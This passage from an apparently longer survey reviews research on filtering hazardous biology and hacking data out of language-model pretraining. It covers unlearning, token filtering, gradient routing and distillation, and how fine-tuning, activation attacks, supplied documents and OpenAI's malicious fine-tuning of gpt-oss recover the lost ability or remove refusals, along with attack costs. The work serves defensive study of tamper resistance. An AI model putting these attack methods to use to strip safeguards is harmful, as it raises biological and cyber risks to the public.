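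The researchers also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Before any attack, it worked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were hidden. A developer who tested the models only without an attack would have had little reason to choose filtering, which takes more work.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model by training it on the same 24,453 hazardous papers they had used to build the filter. They went through the collection twice, for about 305 million tokens and just over 10,000 steps. The longest attack in the ten earlier studies they compared had 3,000 steps. They ran four versions of their own attack, two that changed all the weights and two that trained a small add-on, and plotted the average.

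All the models improved at hazardous biology. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little training. The filtered models improved more slowly, and on average they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues had defined a filtered model as resistant to the attack if it stayed below the unfiltered one.

One attack was more successful than the average. EleutherAI later published one of the attacked models, *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*, with a description that gives exact scores. The table compares them with the other results on the corrected multiple-choice test.

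| Model | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | Higher, and above the average for the filtered models |
| Strong filter | 34.56% | 43.43% in the best saved copy, at step 6,500 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | Slightly below the filtered models | Back to the unfiltered model's level after little training |

By step 6,500, the strongly filtered model had caught up with the unfiltered model as it was before any attack. Its gain of nearly nine points is too large to be explained by luck, even though EleutherAI selected the copy with the highest score and chance can shift a score of this size on 868 questions by about three points either way. The attacker would still have had a working model, since its score on the general exam MMLU had fallen only from 44.3% to 42.7%.

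Whether filtering "resisted" the attack therefore depends on which model the filtered one is compared with. An unfiltered model given the same extra training is still more useful to an attacker. But after 6,500 steps of that training, a developer can't rely on the filtered model knowing less than an ordinary one. The University of Oxford (2025) announced that the filtered model withstood training on up to 25,000 papers and had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The first claim holds for the average of the four runs, measured against the unfiltered model. The second is too strong, because the training raised the model's score substantially.

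### Training on harmless text

The researchers repeated the attack with ordinary Wikipedia articles in place of the hazardous papers. Circuit breaking again failed quickly, even though the articles taught the model nothing about hazardous biology. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change.

The clearest difference between the two methods is that circuit breaking leaves hazardous knowledge in the weights, while a filtered model has much less of it for an attacker to recover. Filtering also protects against accidents, since a company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its own unrelated documents is unlikely to give it hazardous knowledge.

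Attacks on the models' activations had mixed results. The researchers searched for small changes to the activations that made the model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied these changes to other questions. This worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test. It failed when the options were hidden, so the changes may have helped the models exploit clues in the options. Filtering resisted these attacks less well than latent adversarial training combined with circuit breaking on the multiple-choice test, but better when the options were hidden.

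### The attacker's bill

The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 chip-hours. *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026), from the chip rental company Jarvislabs, lists a standard price of $4.59 an hour and a price of $2.29 for rentals the company can interrupt. For the H100s used in training, IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour.

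| Job | Chip-hours | Price per chip-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, interruptible rental | 34 | $2.29 | $78 |
| Attack, standard rental | 34 | $4.59 | $156 |
| Attack, largest cloud companies | 34 | $10.00 to $10.60 | $340 to $360 |
| Training one model, cheapest rental | 15,632 | $1.49 | $23,300 |
| Training one model, most expensive rental | 15,632 | $6.98 | $109,100 |

The price for the largest cloud companies comes from Jarvislabs, which competes with them. *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), by Hyperbolic, another rental company, put Amazon's prepaid rate at about $6 to $7 in July. At that rate the attack would cost between $203 and $234, so it is cheap at any of these prices.

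Training a model took about 460 times as many chip-hours as attacking it. With the attack priced at the standard rental rate, training cost 150 to 700 times as much. The researchers' expenses were higher because their $476,000 computing contract covered all the project's pretraining runs.

The best saved copy needed about 61% of the steps, so at the same speed an attacker could have produced it in a little over ten hours for about $95. An attacker could also run a hundred full attacks with different settings for about $15,600, which is less than the lowest price of training one model. The cost of an attack grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model and the amount of text, so the same attack on a similar model ten times larger would cost about $1,600.

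### What "resists 10,000 steps" means without a deadline

An attack of ten thousand steps is long by the standards of earlier research, but two processors can finish it in less than a day. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can manage 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill for thousands more. They describe filtering as resistant rather than robust, and don't expect it to survive fine-tuning on an unlimited amount of good text.

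The step count also reflects where the researchers stopped, so they didn't show that the filtered models would remain behind after 20,000 steps or after training on different material. But extra steps on the same papers may not help much. In the run that EleutherAI published, the score peaked at step 6,500, with about 4,000 steps left. For an attacker with no deadline, the main limit may therefore be a shortage of new, relevant text.

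Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP's questions and collections of papers. From that figure, O'Brien and colleagues infer that a good set of training texts could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. That would be hundreds of times the price of the computing. But the $200,000 also paid for experts to write thousands of test questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers are public.

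The attacker in the Deep Ignorance experiment had an unusual advantage, because the training papers were the ones from which WMDP's makers had drawn questions and so matched the test closely. An attacker with a random selection of biology papers would probably make slower progress. But someone who studied the problem for months might find a better training method than the four the researchers tried. The researchers describe their results as only a lower bound on what an attack could achieve.

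### Later tests with other measures

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the strongly filtered and unfiltered models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Like SpecDef, Rosati's earlier defence, their method rewrites a model's weights without changing its answers, but it can speed up later training as well as slow it down. The rewriting requires no training or data.

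They then trained the models for 293 steps on some of WMDP's biology questions and tested them on those questions and on others they had held back.

| Model | Questions used in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten for faster training | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten for slower training | 61.5% | 42.7% |

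Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may give little or no resistance once an attacker can rewrite the model without changing its answers. Their results support a narrower conclusion. The rewritten filtered model caught up completely with the unfiltered one on the questions used in training, but a model can improve on those by memorising the answers. On the held-back questions, its disadvantage shrank from about 15 points to 6. Each average comes from three runs, which varied a good deal. The attack was also short and used a simpler training rule than the original attacks, and they note that other rules need their own analysis. Still, the rewriting takes little compute and removed more than half of filtering's advantage on the held-back questions, and the original attacks hadn't included anything like it.

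The paper also gives a mathematical reason for caution. Even if a model contains no information about the excluded documents, that doesn't set a minimum number of training steps for learning them, because how fast it learns depends on how its weights respond to training. The researchers construct a simple model that contains no information about the correct answers and learns them in a single step. Their example is artificial, but it shows that a developer can't infer slow recovery from missing information alone.

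Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured recovery by how well a model predicted medical text, and found that it took far less training. They filtered medical documents out of the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. The model then had to be trained on only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, which measured recovery by exam score, the best attacked copy was trained on about 190 million tokens before it matched the original unfiltered model.

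The experiments differ in subject, model size and data, so the ratio between these figures isn't meaningful. But the choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while answering an exam question usually requires a particular fact. A developer could describe the same filtered model as easy or hard to retrain, depending on which measure they report. Glarou and Jaggi raised their figure about twentyfold by also training the model against medical text during pretraining.

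Filtering was much less effective in Evo 2, a model that reads genetic sequences instead of sentences. Its developers had left viruses that infect humans and related organisms out of the training data. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, researchers restored the missing ability with 50 steps of fine-tuning on a small set of related data, which took less than an hour on one H100. The model generalised from the related data to what its developers had excluded. Facts in written biology may be harder to recover this way, because knowing one fact often doesn't help a model infer another.

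### Giving the model the text

An attacker doesn't have to train a filtered model if the missing information fits in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new multiple-choice questions, which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from summaries of hazardous papers. The closed-book version gives the model only the question, and the open-book version adds the summary that contains the answer.

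The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book version. When given the summary, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering had removed knowledge of the subject but not the ability to understand text about it, and a useful assistant needs that ability for its other tasks.

Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer even when the summary contained the answer, because circuit breaking disrupts any processing of hazardous biology, wherever the text comes from. The combination also resisted attacks that used prompts with 16 worked examples or changed the activations better than filtering alone did. The combination may have made fine-tuning slightly harder as well.

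But no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text. The fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, and the text provided the facts. Anyone with a private copy of the model can do both, so circuit breaking gives only modest extra protection against such an attacker. It is more useful on a provider's server, where users can supply text but usually can't change the weights.

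### Could the attacker just read the paper?

One objection to the open-book test is that someone who has found the right document could read it without the model. O'Brien and colleagues make this point themselves, and think a model with a search tool probably adds little when a person could use the same tool directly.

This is a good answer for the open-book test in Deep Ignorance. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert with the summary at hand, so a filtered model that answers them has done nothing the attacker couldn't do. The answer is weaker for other kinds of help. A model can read hundreds of papers, translate them, explain unfamiliar terms, find where two procedures conflict, and suggest why an experiment failed. A novice with the same papers might take years to learn to do this. The open-book test didn't measure any of these abilities, and the 6.9-billion-parameter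 models would probably have done badly at them.

The objection will therefore become weaker as models improve at research. A filtered model with strong general reasoning and a working knowledge of ordinary biology could fill many gaps in its knowledge from supplied documents. Filtering would still hinder an attacker who doesn't know which documents to look for, or who needs details that nobody has published. The model would also lack the background that helps an expert see which of several papers is wrong.

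A model's ability to use supplied text can even be an advantage for a company that hosts the model itself. The company could keep hazardous knowledge out of the weights and put it in a separate library that the model can search only for approved scientists. Nobody can enforce that restriction on a copy that runs elsewhere.

### False documents and harmful attitudes

The researchers also tried replacing the filtered-out knowledge with false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, such as altered numbers and names. The other mixed the original subjects with so much irrelevant school biology that the text was partly nonsense. The researchers trained strongly filtered models on these documents during the annealing stage. They expected that an attacker would have to correct the false information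 before teaching the models accurate information.

The false documents slowed fine-tuning slightly on the multiple-choice test but didn't otherwise help, and in several tests they raised the models' scores on hazardous biology. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models the subject's vocabulary, which made them better at guessing. The researchers also rewrote each document separately, so the errors probably contradicted one another and didn't teach the models a coherent false belief. Anthropic had earlier reported success with false documents on a smaller scale, so a more careful version might work.

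Filtering also did little to change how readily a model gives harmful answers. The researchers tested two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter assistant from another group, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. Fine-tuning on 3,900 harmful examples broke both, and the filtered version was only slightly more resistant. The filtered version was considerably easier to break with prompts containing examples of harmful answers.

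O'Brien and colleagues explain this by distinguishing knowledge from attitudes. A specialised fact appears in a small share of documents, and a model that isn't trained on those documents can't easily work the fact out. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request requires no specialised knowledge, so a model can learn to do it from almost any text, including a few examples in a prompt. The results fit this explanation, which the researchers present as a hypothesis, but they come from small models.

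### Small models and a convenient test

The unfiltered model in this experiment was weak. It scored 43.0% on the corrected multiple-choice test, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size trained on far more text, scored 64.6%. The filtered models only had to stay below the unfiltered model's score to count as resistant. A stronger model would lose more knowledge from filtering, but it might also learn faster from an attacker's documents. We can't tell from this experiment which effect is larger.

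The researchers built the filter from the papers behind the test, so the filter, the test and the attack all shared one definition of hazardous biology. Developers may not have that advantage in other fields. A developer who wants to remove knowledge of chemical weapons or hacking has to define what counts as hazardous first, and an imprecise definition will either leave gaps or remove material that legitimate users need. The researchers didn't measure how many hazardous documents the filter missed in the real training data, because labelling enough of it by hand would have been too much work. They also trained the classifier only on English, which is a weakness when the data includes other languages.

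As usual, multiple-choice scores are an imperfect measure of how much a model can help in practice. An attacked model could regain its score without becoming useful, and a filtered model that scores near chance could still help with general laboratory technique.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments on text models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, in which filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in larger models. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, however, the amount of text needed to retrain a filtered model fell slightly as models grew, from about 130,000 tokens at 113 million parameters to 100,000 at a billion. Filtering may therefore remove more knowledge from larger models without increasing the amount of text needed to restore it.

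## Other ways of keeping knowledge out of the weights

The filter in the Deep Ignorance experiment kept or dropped whole documents. A filter like this loses the harmless parts of every document it drops and misses hazardous passages in the documents it keeps. Researchers have tried three alternatives: hiding individual words, steering unwanted knowledge into weights that they later delete, and training a new model on the outputs of an unlearned one. The language models in these experiments have at most about 2 billion parameters, and most of the subjects are harmless stand-ins for hazardous ones, such as medicine or Korean.

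### Hiding words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medicine out of a model while preserving biology. They chose medicine because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Medical content was scattered so widely that only about 23% of the documents in their training data contained no medical tokens. A document filter flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical.

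The token filter uses a small classifier to mark each token as medical or not. The classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, because "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. The model is then trained in one of two ways. With loss masking, the marked tokens stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Token removal also replaces each marked token with a placeholder, so the model never receives it as input. If a biography mentions a heart operation, a document filter has to keep or drop the whole biography, while a token filter affects only the words about the operation.

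Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. Their written answers were often absurd. One answer, from a model trained with loss masking, listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism in adults.

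### What "compute slowdown" measures

The paper's best-known result is a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. To calculate it, the researchers measured how well a filtered model predicts medical text, and estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict it equally well:

compute slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an ordinary model needs for the same loss on medical text.

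At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal caused a slowdown of over 7,000, meaning that an ordinary model could match the filtered model on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the training computation. The slowdown for document filtering was about 30. Both figures rose with model size because filtered models improved at medical text more slowly than ordinary models as they grew. The computation needed for training that balances model size and data grows roughly with the square of model size, so a slowdown of 7,000 makes the largest model trained with token removal about as good at medical text as an ordinary model with about 22 million parameters.

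The 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't apply to an attacker, however. It describes training on text with the medicine removed, while an attacker trains on medical text and starts from a model already trained on English and biology. To measure this attack, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical articles, with the settings that worked fastest, until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as one unlearned with RMU. The model with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one with token removal 13 times.

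Larger filtered models lagged further behind before the attack, but attacking them took a smaller share of the original training computation. RMU weakened faster with model size than filtering did, so filtering's lead grew. Glarou and Jaggi later adopted the same measure of relearning. Rathi and Radford judged recovery only by how well the retrained models predicted medical text, not by whether they could answer medical questions.

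Token filtering also has to start early. In models with up to 521 million parameters, starting it 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Labelling errors also weaken it, and the first few errors have the largest effect. A developer can compensate by hiding more tokens, but this reduces the model's other abilities to some extent. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of size could reverse in very capable models, which might learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

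### Steering knowledge into weights that can be deleted

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, designed for labels that miss some of the unwanted text. The model trains on the labelled text instead of skipping it, but that text can change only a designated set of weights, which the developer deletes after training.

A model with two weights shows why this can tolerate missing labels. Suppose its prediction on some subject is a + b, the right answer is 1, and only a belongs to the designated set. Labelled examples change only a and bring it to 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.1. Training on an unlabelled example can change both weights, so each rises by 0.05 to close that gap. After the developer deletes a, the model keeps only 0.05 of the knowledge. A data filter removes the labelled examples, so the unlabelled ones start from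 an error of 1 and can teach the model the whole subject, and there is no designated weight to delete.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In real training, labelled and unlabelled examples are mixed together, so more knowledge leaks into the other weights than in this example. The effect also requires the designated weights to contribute to predictions on unlabelled text. Another method, which ran a separate module for each kind of text, did not show this benefit.

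Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories. They tried to remove the model's knowledge of stories that mentioned forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data, then attacked it by fine-tuning on 64 such stories. When every forest story was labeled, data filtering withstood the attack best. After a correction for the general damage it did to the model, gradient routing was about as durable as RMU. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering both before and after the attack. The more text the researchers routed, the worse the model became at other stories.

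They also tried a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the designated weights at first harmed performance on ordinary text even more than on hazardous biology text. The researchers repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then attacked it with 20 steps of training on two examples of hazardous biology text. After the attack, its loss was still 0.18 above the original model's on hazardous biology text, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. The deletion evidently removed something specific to the subject, but an attack with two examples is a very weak test.

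### A stricter version, tested on Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks training signals as they pass through the network, which disturbs other weights and lets some knowledge leak outside the designated set. The variant computes all the updates normally, then cancels those to weights outside that set. It also switches the designated weights off while the model trains on some clearly harmless text, so that the model learns to work without them.

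The researchers first measured how much knowledge leaks when labels are missing. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. The finished model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. If the same labels had been used to filter the training data, all of the unlabelled text would have leaked. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. But the unlabelled text was a random sample of the Spanish, whereas a real classifier tends to miss documents that look unusual, and those may be harder for the model to absorb.

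A second experiment used real classification errors. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on the English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, relying on Wikipedia's topic labels. A weak filter dropped the biology articles, and a strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. The researchers then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on equal amounts of biology text and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. In the table, lost computation is the share of the original training that was in effect wasted for a subject.

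| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn | Computation lost, neighbouring sciences | Computation lost, general subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million | Not given | Not given |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 7% | Gain of 10% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 67% | Gain of 15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million | 38% | 5% |

The filtered models improved on general subjects because the freed training time went to those subjects. Selective gradient masking took as long to undo as the strict filter and did less damage to knowledge of the neighbouring sciences. Some of its durability may come from making the model slightly worse overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared the masked model with a weakly filtered one of equal general ability, the two relearned at the same pace in the later stages of the attack. The advantage of masking is therefore that it copes with poor labels,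 and it offers little extra resistance to an attacker who has biology text.

One training run also yields two models, a complete one for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else. A developer who publishes the reduced model must delete the designated weights rather than just switch them off, because an attacker could switch them back on. The method also weakens the complete model, which learned biology very inefficiently in the strictest version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a successor from July 2026, gives each restricted subject its own small module, so a developer can combine modules as needed. It describes a similar trade-off, in which letting restricted text change the shared weights makes the complete model more competent but the separation less clean. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which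 use only some of their components for each token, by moving hazardous knowledge into components that the developer can remove.

### Training a new model on an unlearned one

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns to each possible next token. Companies often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to keep knowledge hidden in the teacher out of the student.

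They began with an idealised case. One model with 100 million parameters had learned English and Korean, and another had learned only English. The researchers trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, on Korean text as well as English. They also trained a third model, with random starting weights, to imitate the English-only one. All three now behaved alike, so no one could have told them apart by testing their outputs. But when the researchers fine-tuned them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model recovered quickly, while the third learned about as slowly as the English-only model.

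In practice, developers don't have a teacher model that completely lacks the unwanted knowledge, so Lee and colleagues approximated one by unlearning. They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, and distilled each resulting model into a fresh one. They tested this on Korean and on arithmetic, where they tried to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. They then attacked the models with up to 500 steps of retraining, counting the most successful of several step sizes. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the models that were only unlearned, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

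The result depends on the teacher. After unlearning with RMU, the arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% after unlearning with the best method. The RMU teacher's student was also less resistant, though still more resistant than a model that had only undergone unlearning.

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To save computation, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of starting over, and then repaired it by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

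θ' = (1 − α) θ + α β N,

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise, and α runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (nothing of the old weight is left). With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2, or about 0.21. Most of the damage comes from shrinking the weight, and the researchers found that α mattered far more than the noise. More damage made the model harder to attack but more expensive to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

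The evidence is weaker for a realistic model. Lee and colleagues applied a milder version, with α = 0.25, to Google's Gemma 2 2B and tested it on WMDP's biology and computer security questions. It slowed relearning in seven kinds of attack. But the model's score on the general exam MMLU fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods balanced usefulness and resistance about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data. A large developer could use more text, so the method seems most practical for companies that already plan to distil a model and can unlearn the hazardous subjects first.

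### Evo 2, a filter that gave way in 50 steps

The developers of the genome model Evo 2 left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, out of its training data. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how well this exclusion held in the 7-billion-parameter version.

Their first test measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a sequence. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on related, held-back ones. When the held-back virus was another species from the same genus, perplexity fell within 50 steps to the level of the harmless sequences in Evo 2's original training data. When they held back a whole genus, fine-tuning helped much less. In one virus family, 1,000 steps lowered perplexity by about 20% but left it above the harmless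 level. In another, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

The second test measured how well the model ranked the effects of mutations, on a scale where 0 means no relation to laboratory measurements and 1 means a perfect ranking. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps, or 28.9 H100-hours, raised the score from 0.034 to 0.164. That is close to the score of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers hadn't excluded these viruses.

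Wei and colleagues also found that a simple statistical model could make predictions from Evo 2's activations without fine-tuning. It scored 0.159 on mutations, which suggests that Evo 2 had learned relevant patterns from the organisms that remained in its training data. However, the same technique reached about two thirds of that score with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that wasn't trained on genetic sequences, so the excluded knowledge can't account for all of Evo 2's score. On a third test, of virulence, the correlation for Evo 2 was 0.46, but this test covered only one type of virus and 332 examples.

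The researchers say the correlations are modest and don't make the model readily exploitable. No unfiltered Evo 2 exists for comparison, so we can't tell how much ability the exclusion removed or how much the fine-tuning restored. ESM 2 is an imperfect substitute because it has a different design and processes proteins instead of genes.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* fills this gap for protein models, comparing ones trained with and without viral proteins. Filtering substantially lowered scores on three viral tasks, though on one of them only in models with at least 650 million parameters. The loss grew with model size, and scores on other proteins mostly held up. Fine-tuning on the excluded virus families then restored the lost performance for under $80. But the models needed data from the family they were tested on, and training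 on other families didn't readily transfer. Evo 2's quick recovery on neighbouring species therefore doesn't prove that a little viral data restores all the lost performance.

### What decides the cost of relearning

The last column of this table shows the kind of effort each attack took, but it can't be used to rank the methods because the experiments used different measures.

| Method | Parameters | Attacker's material | Effort to restore the ability |
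|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal | 1.8 billion | Medical articles | 13 times as much text as after RMU |
| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | Biology articles mixed with others | 7 times as much biology text as after RMU |
| Unlearning, then distillation | 100 million | Korean text | In the best cases, close to that for a filtered model |
| Excluding viruses from Evo 2 | 7 billion | Other species of the same genus | 50 steps |
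| Excluding viruses from Evo 2 | 7 billion | Other genera of the same family | Not restored in 1,000 or 2,000 steps |

Computation is rarely the obstacle. Fine-tuning takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens arithmetic operations. In the Wikipedia experiment, the attacker needed 92 million biology tokens and 92 million other tokens, so fine-tuning took about 2.8 × 10^17 operations. An H100 running at a third of its top speed would finish in about 14 minutes and cost around $1 at $4 an hour. If a model with a trillion parameters needed the same amount of text and used all its weights for every token, the computation would cost about $3,700. That is still a small sum for an organised group, so the cost of the attack depends mainly on the text.

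How much text an attacker needs depends on what the model can still infer from related knowledge. Species in one genus have similar genetic sequences, so examples from some teach the model about the others. But removing neighbouring subjects from the training data may not help the developer much. The strict Wikipedia filter removed medicine, chemistry and the environment as well as biology, but raised the text needed for relearning only from 85 million to 92 million tokens. It also cut the model's effective training in those sciences by two thirds.

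An attacker may still need a lot of text. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the Wikipedia data, or about 137 million. To undo the strict filter, the attacker had to supply two thirds as much biology as the unfiltered model had seen. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text for a larger model, so the amount varies with the data, the model and perhaps how well the attacker tunes the training.

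Whether the data is public may matter more than how much of it the attacker needs. Medical articles, Wikipedia and the virus sequences in the Evo 2 study are all freely available, so these attackers only had to download them. The protein researchers suggest restricting access to the data that dual-use tasks require, which is more promising because their models depend on data from each virus family. Restriction works best for unpublished data, because copies of a public dataset are as hard to recall as a model's released weights. When a subject's literature is already public, filtering delays the attacker by the time it takes to collect the right texts and train on them.

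It is uncertain how hard relearning would be in the largest models. The protein researchers found that it took more training in larger models and might become a substantial obstacle in much larger ones. In the medical experiments, relearning took a smaller share of the original training computation as models grew. The Deep Ignorance models, with 6.9 billion parameters, are the largest discussed so far for which researchers trained an unfiltered twin. Leading open-weight models are more than a hundred times that size.

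## Data removal in released models: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI and Moonshot AI have both removed data from the training of widely used open-weight models and published measurements of the result. OpenAI reduced the biology data for gpt-oss, released in August 2025, and then ran its own attack on the model. Moonshot removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, and compared it with a version trained on that data. Both models kept most of the measured ability.

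### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers of open-weight models usually report how often a model refuses harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this describes only the released version, which an attacker can change. Their team at OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking, a process they called malicious fine-tuning.

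The imagined attacker has technical expertise, specialised training data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't train a model of this quality from scratch. This attacker has far more resources than the one in the Deep Ignorance experiment.

The researchers mainly used reinforcement learning, with the software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning and to answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared program or file to find hidden text.

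They compared the results with those of three open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals.

| Biology test | What it asks for | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
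| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts, level with the other open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | 80% | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Causes of failed experiments, from unpublished protocols | Top fifth of 12 experts | Below o3, clearly above the other open models |

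The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on every test except Tacit Knowledge. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access by three to five points. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. Having several copies answer each question and taking the most common answer didn't help.

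The attack improved hacking performance much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model broke into any of the five simulated computer networks without hints, even though four were easy. Gpt-oss already attempted all the hacking tasks without refusing, so removing refusals didn't help. It mostly failed because of mistakes such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early.

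### What hundreds of tries would add

Wallace and colleagues also estimated what repeated attempts would achieve. They modelled the share of challenges solved within k tries as

1 − (1 − p)^(k^a).

With a = 1, this is the formula for independent tries, each with a chance p of success. A smaller a means that tries tend to fail in the same way. If a were 0.5, 100 tries would have the same chance of success as 10 independent ones. The researchers estimated from their fitted curve that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

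This many tries would probably deter someone who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not someone searching open-source code for flaws on private hardware. The estimate also depends on the chosen formula, which approaches 100% as k grows and so assumes that the model could eventually solve every challenge. If the model can never solve some of them, the real curve would level off below 100%.

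### Half the biology data and no visible loss

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology content out of gpt-oss's pretraining data, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and cut several general biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues examined the second measure by removing refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability trained without that cut, and comparing the two. Gpt-oss did about as well on the biology tests as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no substantial visible effect.

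This doesn't contradict the Deep Ignorance result, because halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than removing every document a filter flags. If a fact appears in five documents and a developer drops each with a probability of one half, the chance that all five disappear is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. Most facts therefore remain in the training data but appear less often.

The two models also differ in more than their biology data, so the comparison could miss a small effect. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the filter for hazardous content. Wallace and colleagues suggest that training the model further on the documents that were filtered out might make it more dangerous than their reinforcement learning did. They also suggest that if halving the data weakened the model only slightly, an attacker who restores the missing half may gain little.

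### How much the worst case might leave out

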